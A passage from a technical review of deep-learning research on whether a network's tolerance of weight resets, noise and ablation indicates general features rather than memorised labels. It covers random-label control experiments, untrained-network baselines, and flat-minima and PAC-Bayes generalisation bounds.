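The last two columns of the table show how well the network could have done if those blocks had stayed frozen at their random values throughout training. The other layers in these frozen networks had all of training to adapt to the random blocks, whereas those in a re-initialised network trained alongside a block that was changing.

On CIFAR10, removing the blocks from ResNet50 before training gave an error of 9.23%, less than one percentage point above the full network, while freezing them gave 11.74%. ResNet101 and ResNet152 did equally well with the blocks frozen or removed. Removal gives the same error at every depth because the three networks differ only in how many of these blocks they have. So resetting one of these blocks can do little harm on CIFAR10 because the task hardly requires them.

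On ImageNet, by contrast, ResNet101 had an error of 41.50% without the blocks, 36.03% with all of them present but frozen at random values, and 32.78% with all of them trained. Adding trained blocks therefore reduced the error by 8.7 points, and adding untrained ones achieved 5.5 points of that reduction, or about 60%. The proportion was almost the same for ResNet152. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the random mixing and the non-linear step that a frozen block still performs, which give the trained layers more features to use. This does not explain the result for ResNet50, which on ImageNet, too, did worse with frozen blocks than without them.

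These comparisons help to separate the reasons why a layer may survive a reset, none of which shows that it learned general features. If the network does equally well with the layer removed, either the task did not require the layer or a skip connection made up for its absence. If removal hurts performance but any random values work, the layer mixes its inputs in a useful way that needs no learning. If re-initialisation is harmless but re-randomisation ruins performance, as on MNIST, the layer's first random values were good enough and the rest of the network has adapted to them.

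### General features in critical layers

An advocate of the inference could reply that it applies to the whole network. If most layers can lose what they learned, the few critical layers must contain whatever makes the network work, and perhaps the general features are there too. The lowest layer supports this reply, because its edge and colour detectors transfer widely and, on MNIST, only this layer could not survive re-initialisation. But then the layer with the most general features is the one that breaks, which reverses the usual reading of a perturbation test.

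The pattern is not universal. *What is being transferred in transfer learning* also locates general features in the lower layers, but reports that the higher layers are more sensitive to changes in their weights. It compares networks that started from pre-trained weights with networks that started from random ones. A lower layer that already detects edges before training on the new task has little left to learn, so it could plausibly stay close to its pre-trained weights. Ranking the layers by sensitivity would then give opposite orders for resets to pre-trained weights and resets to random weights.

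### Fifty ways of training one network

Zhang and colleagues varied the architecture and the task. In *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024) varied the training method instead. They collected fifty ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet and re-randomised individual layers rather than whole blocks.

For each of 10,000 images, they compared the probabilities that the network gave to the classes before and after the reset. They used cosine distance, which is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no class in common. A layer's "criticality" is the average distance over all the images. They did not measure accuracy, which can stay the same even if criticality rises, for example when the network replaces one wrong answer with another.

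No layer was dispensable in all fifty networks. One layer in the third stage had an average criticality of 36%, but reached 95% in a network trained with PixMix, a method that alters the training photographs. The first and last layers were critical in every network, as were most of the layers that open a new stage, where no plain skip connection is available.

Good generalisation can accompany either a high or a low tolerance of resets. PixMix networks had the highest average criticality of all and no dispensable layers, yet PixMix is known to improve several aspects of safety besides test accuracy. Modern training recipes, which combine many small improvements and often train for longer, produce networks that generalise much better on many datasets. These recipes made the deeper layers easier to replace but the early layers more critical.

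Across all fifty networks, those with lower average criticality tended to be more accurate on ImageNet, with a rank correlation of −0.46. Most of this correlation came from adversarially trained networks, which learn from images altered to fool them. These networks use more of their layers as the alterations get stronger. Without them, the correlation was −0.17, which Gavrikov and colleagues call faint. They think a causal link between criticality and accuracy is unlikely.

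The measurements are rough. Each reset was repeated three times, and the standard error was as high as 45% for a few layers in some networks. The batch normalisation layers also kept their trained values, to avoid disrupting the signal, so some of what the network had learned remained next to each randomised layer. Even so, a strong general connection between surviving resets and generalising should have been visible across fifty networks with the same architecture and training set.

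Experiments with robot controllers give a further hint that varied training data makes a network use more of its capacity. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) compared simulated robot arms trained with and without random changes to the scene's appearance. Using several tests, including layer re-initialisation, they concluded that training on changing scenes requires more representational capacity. The arms trained this way coped better with unfamiliar visual changes, but under some training conditions they failed on the simulator's plain default scene.

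### Structure that was there before training

Researchers who study explanations of image classifiers use the same resets, but draw the opposite conclusion when an explanation survives them. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected a classifier's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They re-randomised a trained network layer by layer, starting from the output, and recomputed the maps at each step. The maps from some methods, such as guided backpropagation, hardly changed when the upper layers were re-randomised. Adebayo and colleagues counted this as a failure, because a map that looks the same with or without training cannot reveal what the network learned. They compared these maps to the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects convincingly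 without any training.

Surviving a weight perturbation counts in favour of a representation in one literature and against a saliency map in the other, partly because the perturbations remove different amounts of what the network learned. Faint noise leaves nearly all of it in place, so a property that can still be read from a layer may well be learned. Resetting a layer and every layer below it removes everything learned up to that point, so a property that can still be read from that layer must come from the input, the architecture or the random weights. Resetting only one layer is an intermediate case, because the layers below it keep what they learned.

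An untrained layer with random weights can preserve all the information in its input. For example, if a layer computes 1,000 random weighted sums of a digit's 784 pixels and applies no nonlinearity, someone who knows the weights can solve for every pixel value. A linear probe can therefore read from this layer anything it could read from the image. Adding a relu to the untrained layer discards some information and makes other properties easier to read.

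The same problem affects a more recent tool, the sparse autoencoder. It describes each activation pattern in a network as a combination of a few directions from a long list, in the hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied it to randomly weighted transformers, the type of network behind most language models. An automated procedure rated the resulting directions about as interpretable as those from trained models. Presumably some of the structure that these directions capture is in the text itself, and a random network preserves it. If a perturbation test used these ratings as its measure, the model's features could appear to survive almost perfectly even if the perturbation had erased everything the model learned.

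Weights can also gain useful structure without correct labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* shows that training on random labels aligns the first layer's weights with the main directions in which the images vary. A network learns a later task faster if it starts from new random weights drawn with the same variances and correlations as these trained weights. When the experimenters drew the weights for all three convolutional layers of a small network this way, it performed as well as one that received the actual layers trained on random labels. So in that network, matching the variances and correlations was enough to produce the benefit, without the individual values that training had found.

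### Comparing with an untrained network

All of this calls for a simple control. Whoever tests a trained network should make the same measurement on an untrained network of the same architecture, with initial weights from the same distribution. Let T be the score of the trained network, P its score after the perturbation, and U the score of the untrained network. The share of the learned improvement that survives is then

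(P − U) / (T − U).

Suppose a probe reads some property correctly 85% of the time from the trained network, 82% after a reset, and 80% from an untrained network. Training added five percentage points and two survived the reset, so the network kept 40% of what training added, not the 96% found by dividing 82 by 85. If the untrained network had scored 82%, the result would be no evidence that anything learned survived. The experimenter should train a new probe for each network and average over several untrained networks, especially if the trained and untrained scores are close, because small errors then change the retained fraction a lot.

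The untrained control usually makes little difference to results on classification accuracy, because an untrained classifier performs at about chance. It matters far more for probes and other measures of what a representation contains.

Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk (2019) added a third network to this comparison in *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes*. They trained InceptionV3, an image network, on photographs of textures, once with correct labels and once with entirely random ones, and compared both with an untrained copy. They fitted probes to an intermediate layer to predict simple properties of each picture, including how much of it was cyan. On pictures not used to fit the probes, the average squared error for cyan was 0.070 in the network with correct labels, 0.032 in the one with random labels and about 200,000 in the untrained one.

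A probe that always predicted one half would have a squared error of at most 0.25 on a share of pixels. The last figure, an error of 200,000, therefore suggests that the fitting procedure broke down on the untrained activations, perhaps because of their scale. It does not show how much information about colour they contained. A fair baseline needs a probe that works properly on the untrained network, such as one fitted to activations rescaled to a standard range.

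Comparing the two trained networks is more useful. The network trained on random labels gave the lower error for cyan and one measure of texture, while the network trained on correct labels gave the lower error for orange and another measure of texture. A representation can therefore pass the control because training made its properties more readable, even if the network had to memorise every label.

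Graziani and colleagues trained a network with six hidden layers on MNIST, varying the fraction of wrong labels, and probed each layer for the area of the digit. Wrong labels did not affect the probe's accuracy in the first layer, but they reduced it more in deeper layers. A perturbation test that measures only how well simple properties survive in the first layer would therefore be unlikely to distinguish a memorising network from one that generalises.

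## Experiments in which memorising networks break sooner

The argument's second premise is that a memorised solution would have broken. Researchers can test this by training two networks of the same design, one on correct labels and one on shuffled labels, and damaging both in the same way. Both can reach nearly perfect accuracy on their own training sets, so researchers can compare how quickly that accuracy falls. The best-known experiment of this type disturbs activations, and a few others disturb weights.

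### Switching off neurons

Morcos and colleagues made the comparison with a small fully connected network on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet. They shuffled varying fractions of the labels and trained every network until it got almost all of its training labels right, including the shuffled ones. Then they switched off more and more neurons in random order, by fixing their activations at zero, and recorded the training accuracy. In the two larger networks, they switched off whole feature maps (the outputs of one filter at every position in the image), and only in the last three layers.

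Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner in all three cases, although those with a larger fraction of shuffled labels did not always lose it sooner than those with a smaller one. The curves show training accuracy, so they do not share the weakness of Salah and Yevick's dropout curves, in which the memorising network had almost no accuracy to lose.

Switching off neurons tests only whether a network depends on particular neurons, so Morcos and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to all the neurons at once, scaled to how much each neuron's activation normally varies. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks trained on shuffled labels were again consistently more sensitive. But the type of damage did affect the results, since fixing a neuron at its average activation did more harm than fixing it at zero.

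The error bars on these curves show the variation across ten random orders of switching off neurons, or ten runs with noise, not across ten separately trained networks. The difference between the networks is clear, but the curves give little idea of how often a memorising network would survive a given amount of damage, which is the rate the Bayesian calculation requires.

Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks*, confirmed on CIFAR-10 that random ablation hurts memorising networks more. They also trained ten networks at each of six levels of label shuffling and approximated the activations of one layer at a time as combinations of a few shared patterns. In the deeper layers, this generally reduced accuracy more for networks trained on more shuffled labels. The networks trained on entirely random labels did not fit the trend, apparently because they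 began to memorise in earlier layers, so they may be a poor guide to how a network that has memorised only part of its training set would respond to damage.

### From activations to weights

Morcos and colleagues emphasise that they perturbed activations rather than weights. In a fully connected network, though, switching off a neuron has exactly the same effect as setting all its outgoing weights to zero, so their MNIST curves also show the effect of a large and highly structured weight perturbation. The equivalence fails for feature maps that a skip connection carries forward, because that path has no weights to set to zero.

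For noise, a short calculation shows how the two cases are related. Suppose a layer with weight matrix A receives activations x from h neurons, so that its output before the non-linear step is Ax. Write ‖·‖ for the square root of the sum of squared entries. If we add random noise to the activations with a typical size of τ‖x‖, the average squared error in the output, as a fraction of the squared output, is

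τ²‖A‖²‖x‖² / (h‖Ax‖²).

If we instead add noise of typical size τ‖A‖ to the weights, we get the same expression. Noise of 10% in the weights therefore damages a single layer's output as much as noise of 10% in the activations. In both cases the damage is small if the ratio ‖Ax‖ / (‖A‖‖x‖) is large, as it is when the layer's weights line up well with its inputs.

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, call the smallest value of this ratio over the training set the layer cushion. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 once with correct labels and once with shuffled ones. Both networks reached 100% training accuracy, but they scored 77.22% and 9.86% respectively on held-out images. The network trained with correct labels had larger cushions, so by the calculation above, its individual layers should have been more robust to weight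 noise proportional to the weights.

The equivalence holds for one layer only. At the layer's output, activation noise is strongest in the directions that the layer amplifies most, while weight noise is equally strong in all directions. Later layers may suppress one more than the other, which can make a large difference. When Arora and colleagues injected noise of 10% into a layer of VGG-19, a deeper network trained on correct labels, its effect shrank rapidly in the layers above. A result for activation noise is therefore reasonable evidence about weight noise in one layer, but weaker evidence about weight noise across the whole network.

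### Weight noise with true and random labels

Two papers from 2017 compare true and random labels by adding noise to the weights. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, trained a network with 600 hidden neurons to distinguish the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and trained another copy on random labels. An optimiser then chose how much noise to add to each weight, balancing the errors the noise caused against a penalty that was lower for wider noise and for weights closer to their initial values.

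The chosen noise raised training error from 0.1% to 2.8% in the network trained on correct labels and from 0.7% to 11.2% in the network trained on random labels. The final penalty was 5,144 for the first network and 201,131 for the second. The optimiser therefore could not find a setting for the memorising network that combined wide noise with few errors.

However, the two networks did not face the same noise. The optimiser started with a tenth of the noise variance, relative to the weights, for the random-label network. It could also change the weights, and it changed those of the random-label network considerably. The error figures therefore describe noise-tolerant settings that the optimiser reached from the trained networks, and do not directly test the trained networks themselves.

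In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017), Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested smaller weight perturbations. They trained VGG networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, with true or random labels, until every network had zero training error. They first measured worst-case sharpness, allowing each weight w to change by up to 0.0005 × (|w| + 1). At the larger sizes they tried, the random-label networks were sharper, as premise 2 predicts. At the smaller sizes, the random-label networks were more robust. Neyshabur and colleagues describe these exceptions as smaller networks, but their caption suggests that they varied the size of the training set.

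They then used Gaussian noise at many strengths and compared the average rise in loss with the size of the weights relative to the noise. For the same rise in loss, such as 0.05, the random-label networks tolerated less noise in proportion to their weights. The gap widened as the training set grew. This supports premise 2 more directly than the activation experiments do, although it comes from one architecture and one set of images. The noise was also only partly proportional to each weight, so rescaling the layers could still change the result.

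Another of their experiments is closer to ordinary training, in which a network probably learns some general features and memorises some examples. They trained networks on 10,000 correctly labelled images and varying numbers of randomly labelled ones. All the networks classified the 10,000 images perfectly, but those that had also learned more random labels did worse on the test set. Worst-case sharpness again predicted these differences poorly, while the comparison of random noise with the size of the weights predicted them better.

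All of these experiments use image classifiers that are small by current standards. Random-label networks remain a standard example in theoretical work such as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), but a matched control for a large language model would require training a second model of the same size on scrambled data. Comparing passages within one model takes less compute. Chen, Han and Miyao did this with activation noise and got the mixed results described earlier.

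### Why memorising networks might break sooner

Morcos and colleagues explain the fragility of memorising networks by proposing that a memorised list uses more of a network's capacity than a rule does. The effect of training-set size in Neyshabur and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. A network has to store every additional random label, whereas an additional correct label mostly follows from the rule it has already learned, so the difference in fragility should grow with the number of examples. A large network can store a short list in a small part of its capacity and need not be fragile, which could explain why worst-case sharpness was lower for the memorising networks at small training-set sizes. For the same reason, a network that has memorised only a few hundred examples among millions would presumably be hard to detect.

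Other evidence on capacity is mixed. Arpit and colleagues found that networks needed more neurons to reach their best validation accuracy when the MNIST training set contained noise, and when CIFAR-10 images were replaced with noise. But when they randomised CIFAR-10 labels, the case closest to Morcos and colleagues' experiment, they saw no relationship between capacity and validation accuracy. This leaves the explanation with less support than one might expect, though it does not directly contradict it, because validation accuracy does not measure how much capacity a network uses.

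A difference in margins might also contribute. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. Neyshabur and colleagues compared four measures of the size of the weights, each divided by the square of the margin, and all four were higher for random labels. The memorising networks therefore had smaller margins relative to the size of their weights. If noise typically shifts the scores by 2 points, it will often overturn an answer with a margin of 1 and rarely one with a margin of 10, whether or not the network memorised the answer. Memorising many labels may make the margins small, but an unfinished or badly tuned training run can too.

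Dziugaite and Roy also trained the random-label networks for longer, because fitting the random labels took 120 passes through the data, compared with 20 for the correct ones. Longer training could therefore explain some of the random-label networks' fragility, as it did in the language models described earlier. An experimenter could check this by training the correct-label network for just as long and reporting the margins of both.

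### Dropout and batch normalisation

A memorising network can also learn to withstand damage. Morcos and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with correct or random labels, using dropout to switch off 10%, 20% or 30% of the neurons at random. All the networks lost little training accuracy until the fraction of neurons removed in testing reached the dropout rate. Beyond that rate, accuracy fell much faster in the networks trained on random labels. This supports the researchers' prediction that a memorising network would make only as many copies of its stored information as the training noise required.

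A perturbation test is therefore informative about such a network only if it does more damage than the network experienced in training. With higher dropout rates, networks also took longer to fit random labels and ended with worse solutions. Arpit and colleagues likewise report that well-tuned dropout can hinder fitting noise without harming generalisation on real data.

On CIFAR-10 with correct labels, convolutional networks trained with batch normalisation were consistently and substantially more robust to switching off feature maps than networks trained without it. A memorising network with batch normalisation might therefore be more robust than a generalising one without it, so the reference networks need the same training recipe as the network being tested.

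### Removing the most important directions

All the damage that Morcos and colleagues did was random. Collins and colleagues instead looked for the directions that account for most of the variation in a layer's activations, and removed those. The order then reversed. The networks without shuffled labels were the most vulnerable, even though they withstood random ablation better. (The title of the relevant figure states the opposite, but the accompanying text is explicit.)

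Collins and colleagues present this as contrary to Morcos and colleagues' interpretation, that generalising networks depend less on single directions. But it is compatible with the capacity explanation. For example, one network might store a rule in 5 of its 100 directions, while another stores a list in 80 of its 100. Removing a random direction would damage the rule 5% of the time and the list 80% of the time. But removing the five most important directions from each network would destroy the rule completely and leave 75 of the 80 directions that hold the list.

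Premise 2 is therefore more plausible for random damage than for targeted damage. Worst-case weight noise is also targeted, which may partly explain why it distinguished networks trained on true labels from those trained on random labels less reliably than Gaussian noise did. Neyshabur and colleagues, however, attribute the failure to not taking the size of the weights into account.

### Networks trained on the same data

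Networks trained on random labels can only memorise. To test whether robustness also tracks generalisation in networks trained on real labels, Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same architecture on unmodified CIFAR-10, varying only the initial weights, the order of the training data and the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. The five networks that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst.

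Morcos and colleagues compared all 200 networks by the area under each one's ablation curve, which is larger for a network that keeps its accuracy longer. The networks fell into separate clusters, as if their reliance on single directions changed abruptly rather than gradually. The researchers suspect that this may be an artefact of the solutions that training happens to find. Networks with larger areas tended to have smaller generalisation error, both overall and within clusters.

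In a separate set of 192 CIFAR-10 networks, trained with different learning rates and batch sizes, the area under the curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. In a single network followed through training, the area began to shrink at about the point where training loss and test loss started to diverge, and across training it had a rank correlation of −0.728 with test loss. The text and the figure caption differ on whether this correlation comes from an MNIST or a CIFAR-10 network. The second correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because successive snapshots of one network are not independent, and any two quantities that drift steadily during training will be correlated.

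Collins and colleagues found a weaker relationship in 96 CIFAR-10 networks that differed in batch size, weight decay and training algorithm. The correlation between the area under the curve and generalisation error was −0.61 for random ablation and −0.82 for their own method of simplifying the activations.

*Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves* (2021) reports a larger test on 550 image classifiers from a 2020 competition on predicting generalisation, covering eight combinations of architecture and dataset. Schiff, Quanz and colleagues plotted each network's training accuracy against perturbation strength. They perturbed the inputs or the first layer's representation by blending two examples, with up to half of the blend coming from the second. They also tried Gaussian noise, but blending predicted generalisation better.

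Schiff and colleagues scored each measure by how much information it gave about the generalisation gap beyond what the training settings gave. Their best single measure averaged 21.41, almost the same as the competition winner's 21.43, and a combination of measures averaged 23.62. But the best single measure scored 42.44 for one architecture on photographs of flowers and only 0.84 for another on CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that they have no theory of when the method works.

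Their results also support testing at several strengths. Some pairs of networks had almost the same accuracy at the strongest perturbation but quite different generalisation gaps. The network with the larger gap had lost its accuracy at a lower strength, which a test at one strength would not have shown. The same could easily happen with weight noise.

### From many networks to one

A correlation across networks is most useful for choosing between them. If robustness and generalisation follow a joint normal distribution, a rank correlation of 0.914 means that the more robust of two randomly chosen networks generalises better about 87% of the time. For the correlation of magnitude 0.61 that Collins and colleagues found, this falls to about 71%. Morcos and colleagues tested a similar kind of selection by repeatedly drawing 48 of their 96 training settings at random and picking the one with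 the largest area under the curve. The chosen setting was the best of the 48 only 13% of the time, but it was among the best five 83% of the time. On average, its test accuracy was about one percentage point below the best available.

These results don't give a threshold for judging a single network. An area that is high for networks without batch normalisation may be low for networks with it. Even Schiff and colleagues' best combined score can only be computed for a set of trained networks, because it depends on how two measures vary across the set.

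The correlations also depend on which networks the experimenters included. Morcos and colleagues varied the learning rate of their 200 networks to produce a wide range of generalisation, and correlations are usually stronger over a wide range than over a narrow one. The learning rate may also affect robustness and generalisation separately. If so, making a network more robust by other means might not improve its generalisation.

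Moreover, these correlations predict performance on test data from the same source as the training data, which is the everyday sense of "general". Morcos and colleagues left other kinds of test data to future work.

To draw a conclusion about one network, an experimenter would need to compare its curve with those of reference networks that have the same architecture, training recipe and number of examples, but were trained with known fractions of shuffled labels. Training several networks at each fraction would show how much the curves vary by chance. Intermediate fractions would matter as much as the extremes, because Collins and colleagues found that entirely random labels were a special case.

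## Theoretical reasons to link weight noise with performance on new data

Theorists offer two main reasons why a network that tolerates weight noise should perform well on new data. The first is that its weights carry little information, perhaps too little to store the training labels. The second is that changing a layer's weights can have the same effect as changing the features that reach the layer, so the network should also cope with new inputs whose features resemble those of its training examples. Both ideas lead to theorems about performance on new data, but the theorems have premises that a noise test does not check.

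### Counting the bits in the weights

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, call a minimum flat if it is a large connected region of weight settings that give nearly the same small error. They approximate this region with a box, which gives each weight an interval of values. Every combination of values from these intervals must leave the network's outputs nearly unchanged, which is a stricter requirement than robustness to random noise.

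To describe such a network, one only has to identify the right interval for each weight. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber repeatedly halve the range of values a weight may have, writing down 1 or 0 for the half that contains the weight, until the remaining interval fits inside the box. Each halving adds one bit, so a weight needs about log₂(range / precision) bits, where the precision is the width of the final interval.

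Suppose a network has a thousand weights, each between −1 and 1. If it works only when every weight is specified to within an interval 0.01 wide, there are 200 possible intervals for each weight. Specifying one weight then takes about 7.6 bits, and specifying the whole network takes about 7,600. If intervals 0.25 wide are precise enough, there are only eight per weight, and the whole network takes 3,000 bits.

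An earlier paper by Hinton and van Camp, *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, explains most clearly why fewer bits should help. They imagine a sender who has the training inputs and the correct outputs, and a receiver who has only the inputs. The sender transmits the network's weights, followed by a correction for each output the network gets wrong. If this message is shorter than a plain list of the outputs, the network must have found some regularity in them. Hinton and van Camp therefore expect good generalisation when the weights contain much less information than the training outputs.

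A robust network can fail this comparison. A thousand random yes-or-no labels contain 1,000 bits, and the robust network in the example takes 3,000 bits to describe. Its tolerance of noise has more than halved the length of its description, but 3,000 bits are still more than enough to store every label.

The number of training examples matters as much as the precision. With eight possible values for each of a thousand weights, there are 2³⁰⁰⁰ possible networks. Each matches n random labels with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the chance that at least one matches them all is at most 2³⁰⁰⁰⁻ⁿ. For 1,000 labels this limit is far above 1, so it excludes nothing. For 4,000 labels it is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The same argument applies to the fragile network only above about 7,600 labels. The difference in robustness therefore affects the conclusion only for training sets of between about 3,000 and 7,600 examples. Either network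 could have memorised random labels for a smaller set, whereas neither could for a larger one.

Similar counting gives a limit on the error for new inputs. A network with a true error rate above e classifies n independent examples correctly with a probability of at most (1 − e)ⁿ. Adding this up over all networks with a description of b bits shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every such network that makes no training errors has a true error rate of at most

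(b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 4.2% for the 3,000-bit network and 10.6% for the 7,600-bit one. For 1,000 examples, it is above 100% for both. The bound applies to the network after all its weights have been rounded at once, and only if that rounded network still classifies the whole training set correctly.

The limit holds for any task, but it is useful only if some network with a short description fits the data. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber acknowledge that if all target functions were equally likely, no method could be expected to generalise better than one that only reduces training error. They assume that real problems tend to have simple solutions. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) gives this assumption some support, reporting that deep networks compressed their training data even when the description included the parameters.

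Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also tried a training method that searches for large boxes. The networks had to say which side of a line a point lay on, and each of the 200 training points had a 5% chance of a wrong label. Noise in the data made 9.27% the lowest achievable test error. Ten ordinary networks kept fitting the mislabelled points and ended 1.2 percentage points above this minimum on average. Ten networks trained to find flat minima ended less than 0.1 points above it. The description-length argument predicts this result, but the method also shut down all but one hidden neuron, and a network with one working neuron can memorise little anyway.

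### The PAC-Bayes bound

Hinton and van Camp found a better way to exploit tolerance of noise than rounding weights to a grid. Sender and receiver agree in advance on a probability distribution P for the weights. After training, the sender has a second distribution, Q, centred on the trained weights and as wide as the network can tolerate. The sender uses random bits to pick exact weights from Q and transmits them in a code based on P. Once the receiver has reconstructed the correct outputs, he can repeat the training, work out Q, and recover the random bits. These bits are an extra message, so their length is subtracted from the length of the coded weights. The net length is the average of ln(Q/P) over weights drawn from Q, which is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions.

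The same quantity appears in PAC-Bayes bounds, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Let P be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ around some weights w₀, such as the network's initial weights, and let Q be noise of the same width around the trained weights w. The terms that depend on the widths cancel, leaving

KL = ‖w − w₀‖² / (2σ²).

With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples,

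true error under noise ≤ training error under noise + √( (KL + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ),

where both errors are averages over the noise. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) presents Maurer's bound, from which this form follows, as an improvement on an earlier one by McAllester.

Suppose that training moved the weights a distance of 10 from w₀, with n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05. If the network tolerates noise of σ = 0.1, the divergence is 5,000, and the gap between the two errors is at most about 0.22. If it tolerates only σ = 0.01, the divergence is 500,000 and the limit is about 2.2, which is uninformative because error rates cannot exceed 1.

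The square root makes the bound looser than necessary when the training error under noise is close to zero. *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010) gives a tighter form, which limits the divergence between the two error rates instead of their difference. If the network makes no training errors under noise of σ = 0.1, the limit on its true error falls from 22% to 9.5%. For σ = 0.01, the limit is still above 99.99%.

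The bound can also be used to prove a version of premise 2: a network that memorises random labels must either make training errors under noise or have weights far from their starting point, w₀. Every network has a true error of one half on random yes-or-no labels. If a network makes no training errors under noise on 50,000 such labels, the tighter bound can hold only if the divergence is at least about 34,650. Converted from natural logarithms to bits, that is almost exactly 50,000, or one per label. For σ = 0.1, the weights must then have moved a distance of at least 26 from w₀, except in the 5% of cases that the bound does not cover.

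The second possibility is easy to overlook in a large network because a distance of 26 spread over a million weights is only about 0.026 per weight, roughly a quarter of the noise. The bound doesn't rule out such a solution, though it also doesn't show that training would find one. An experimenter applying this version of premise 2 must therefore measure how far the weights moved as well as how much noise they tolerate. Neyshabur and colleagues similarly conclude from a related bound that sharpness limits a network's capacity only in combination with the size of its weights.

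Dziugaite and Roy's penalties for their digit classifiers are KL divergences of this kind. With MNIST's 60,000 training images, the penalty for random labels puts the square-root limit above 1. For several networks trained on correct labels, their bounds on test error ranged from 16% to 22%. As far as they knew, these were the first such bounds below 100% for networks with many more weights than training examples. Testing on held-out images gave a bound of about 3%.

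Three conditions apply to these figures. The experimenter must fix P, including its width, before seeing the data, or accept a small extra penalty for choosing the width later from a list drawn up in advance. The training examples must be independent draws from the distribution on which the network will be used. The guarantee covers only the average error of noisy copies of the network. To extend it to the network itself, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) assumes that adding noise does not lower the test error. This is plausible at the end of training, as the paper remarks, but need not hold for all weights.

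A bound's tightness does not determine how well it ranks networks by generalisation. According to *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), a bound based on worst-case noise is always looser than the one based on random noise, yet it correlated better with generalisation. Neyshabur and colleagues found that when they widened a small MNIST network beyond 128 hidden neurons, test error kept falling but a measure combining sharpness and weight size did not.

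### Weight changes as feature changes

The bounds above treat a network as a list of weights and ignore its layers. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, start from a layer. They split the network at that point and write its output as

f(x) = g(wφ(x)).

Here φ(x) is the list of m features that the lower layers compute from the input x, w is the matrix of weights that the chosen layer applies to them, and g stands for everything that follows. Now let A be any m-by-m matrix and change the features from φ to φ + Aφ. Because matrix multiplication is associative,

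g(w(φ + Aφ)) = g(wφ + wAφ) = g((w + wA)φ).

Changing the features by Aφ therefore has exactly the same effect as changing the weights by wA. For example, if the features are 3 and 4 and the weights are 2 and 1, the layer's output is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. Raising either the first feature or the first weight by 10% changes the output to 10.6.

The identity holds for one layer at a time, with the same matrix A applied to every example. It does not cover noise in the layers below, which changes φ itself. Within these limits, adding noise to a layer's weights also tests how the network responds to feature patterns that are close to those of its training examples but did not appear in training.

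Such a network will not necessarily do well on new inputs. *Rényi Sharpness* states that the loss on new data is at most the average loss on slightly altered training inputs, plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. But this bound has no term corresponding to the KL divergence, and its proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires weights chosen independently of the training examples. The bound therefore can't hold in general for a trained network. For example, a lookup table whose outputs stay the same when its inputs change slightly would have almost no loss on the altered training inputs, even if it did badly on new data.

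Petzka and colleagues avoid this mistake by stating what else has to be true. Around the features φ<sub>i</sub> of each training example they place a small cloud of nearby feature patterns, such as those produced by random matrices A of limited size. Let C be the network's average loss over all the clouds, with equal weight for each training example and with the correct label for each point in a cloud. Then

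true loss − training loss = (true loss − C) + (C − training loss).

The first bracket measures representativeness, which is how well the clouds represent the whole data distribution. The second measures feature robustness, which is how much the loss changes between the training examples and their surroundings. A network is feature robust if this change stays below a chosen limit for all perturbations up to a given size.

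The decomposition holds for any network and any clouds, because C cancels. If the clouds shrink to single points, the feature robustness term is zero and the representativeness term equals the whole generalisation gap. A small feature robustness term is therefore not enough to show that a network generalises. The argument works only if the clouds are wide enough to make the representativeness term small and the network still performs well throughout them.

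### Relative flatness

To connect feature robustness with curvature, suppose that the layer has a single output, so that w is a single row of m weights, and let A be a random rotation scaled by a small number δ. The weight change wA then has length δ‖w‖ and points in a random direction. At a minimum, the reasoning behind the trace formula gives an average rise in training loss of about

δ²‖w‖² tr(H) / (2m),

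where H contains the second derivatives with respect to this layer's weights. Petzka and colleagues call ‖w‖² tr(H) the relative flatness of the layer, although a low value means that the layer is flat. For a layer with several outputs, they add up the products ⟨w<sub>s</sub>, w<sub>t</sub>⟩ tr(H<sub>st</sub>) over all pairs of rows s and t. Because the size of the weights multiplies the curvature, scaling one layer up and another down leaves the measure unchanged, which removes this part of the rescaling problem.

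Petzka and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with different initial weights, learning rates, batch sizes and optimisers, obtaining 110 solutions. Relative flatness correlated more strongly with the generalisation gap than the trace of the Hessian, the Fisher–Rao norm, a PAC-Bayes measure or the size of the weights. Randomly rescaling the layers sharply weakened the correlation for every measure except relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm.

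Their theorem, by contrast, gives little assurance about realistic networks. It limits the generalisation gap to a sum of terms, one of which is relative flatness, multiplied by

n<sup>−2/(4 + m)</sup>.

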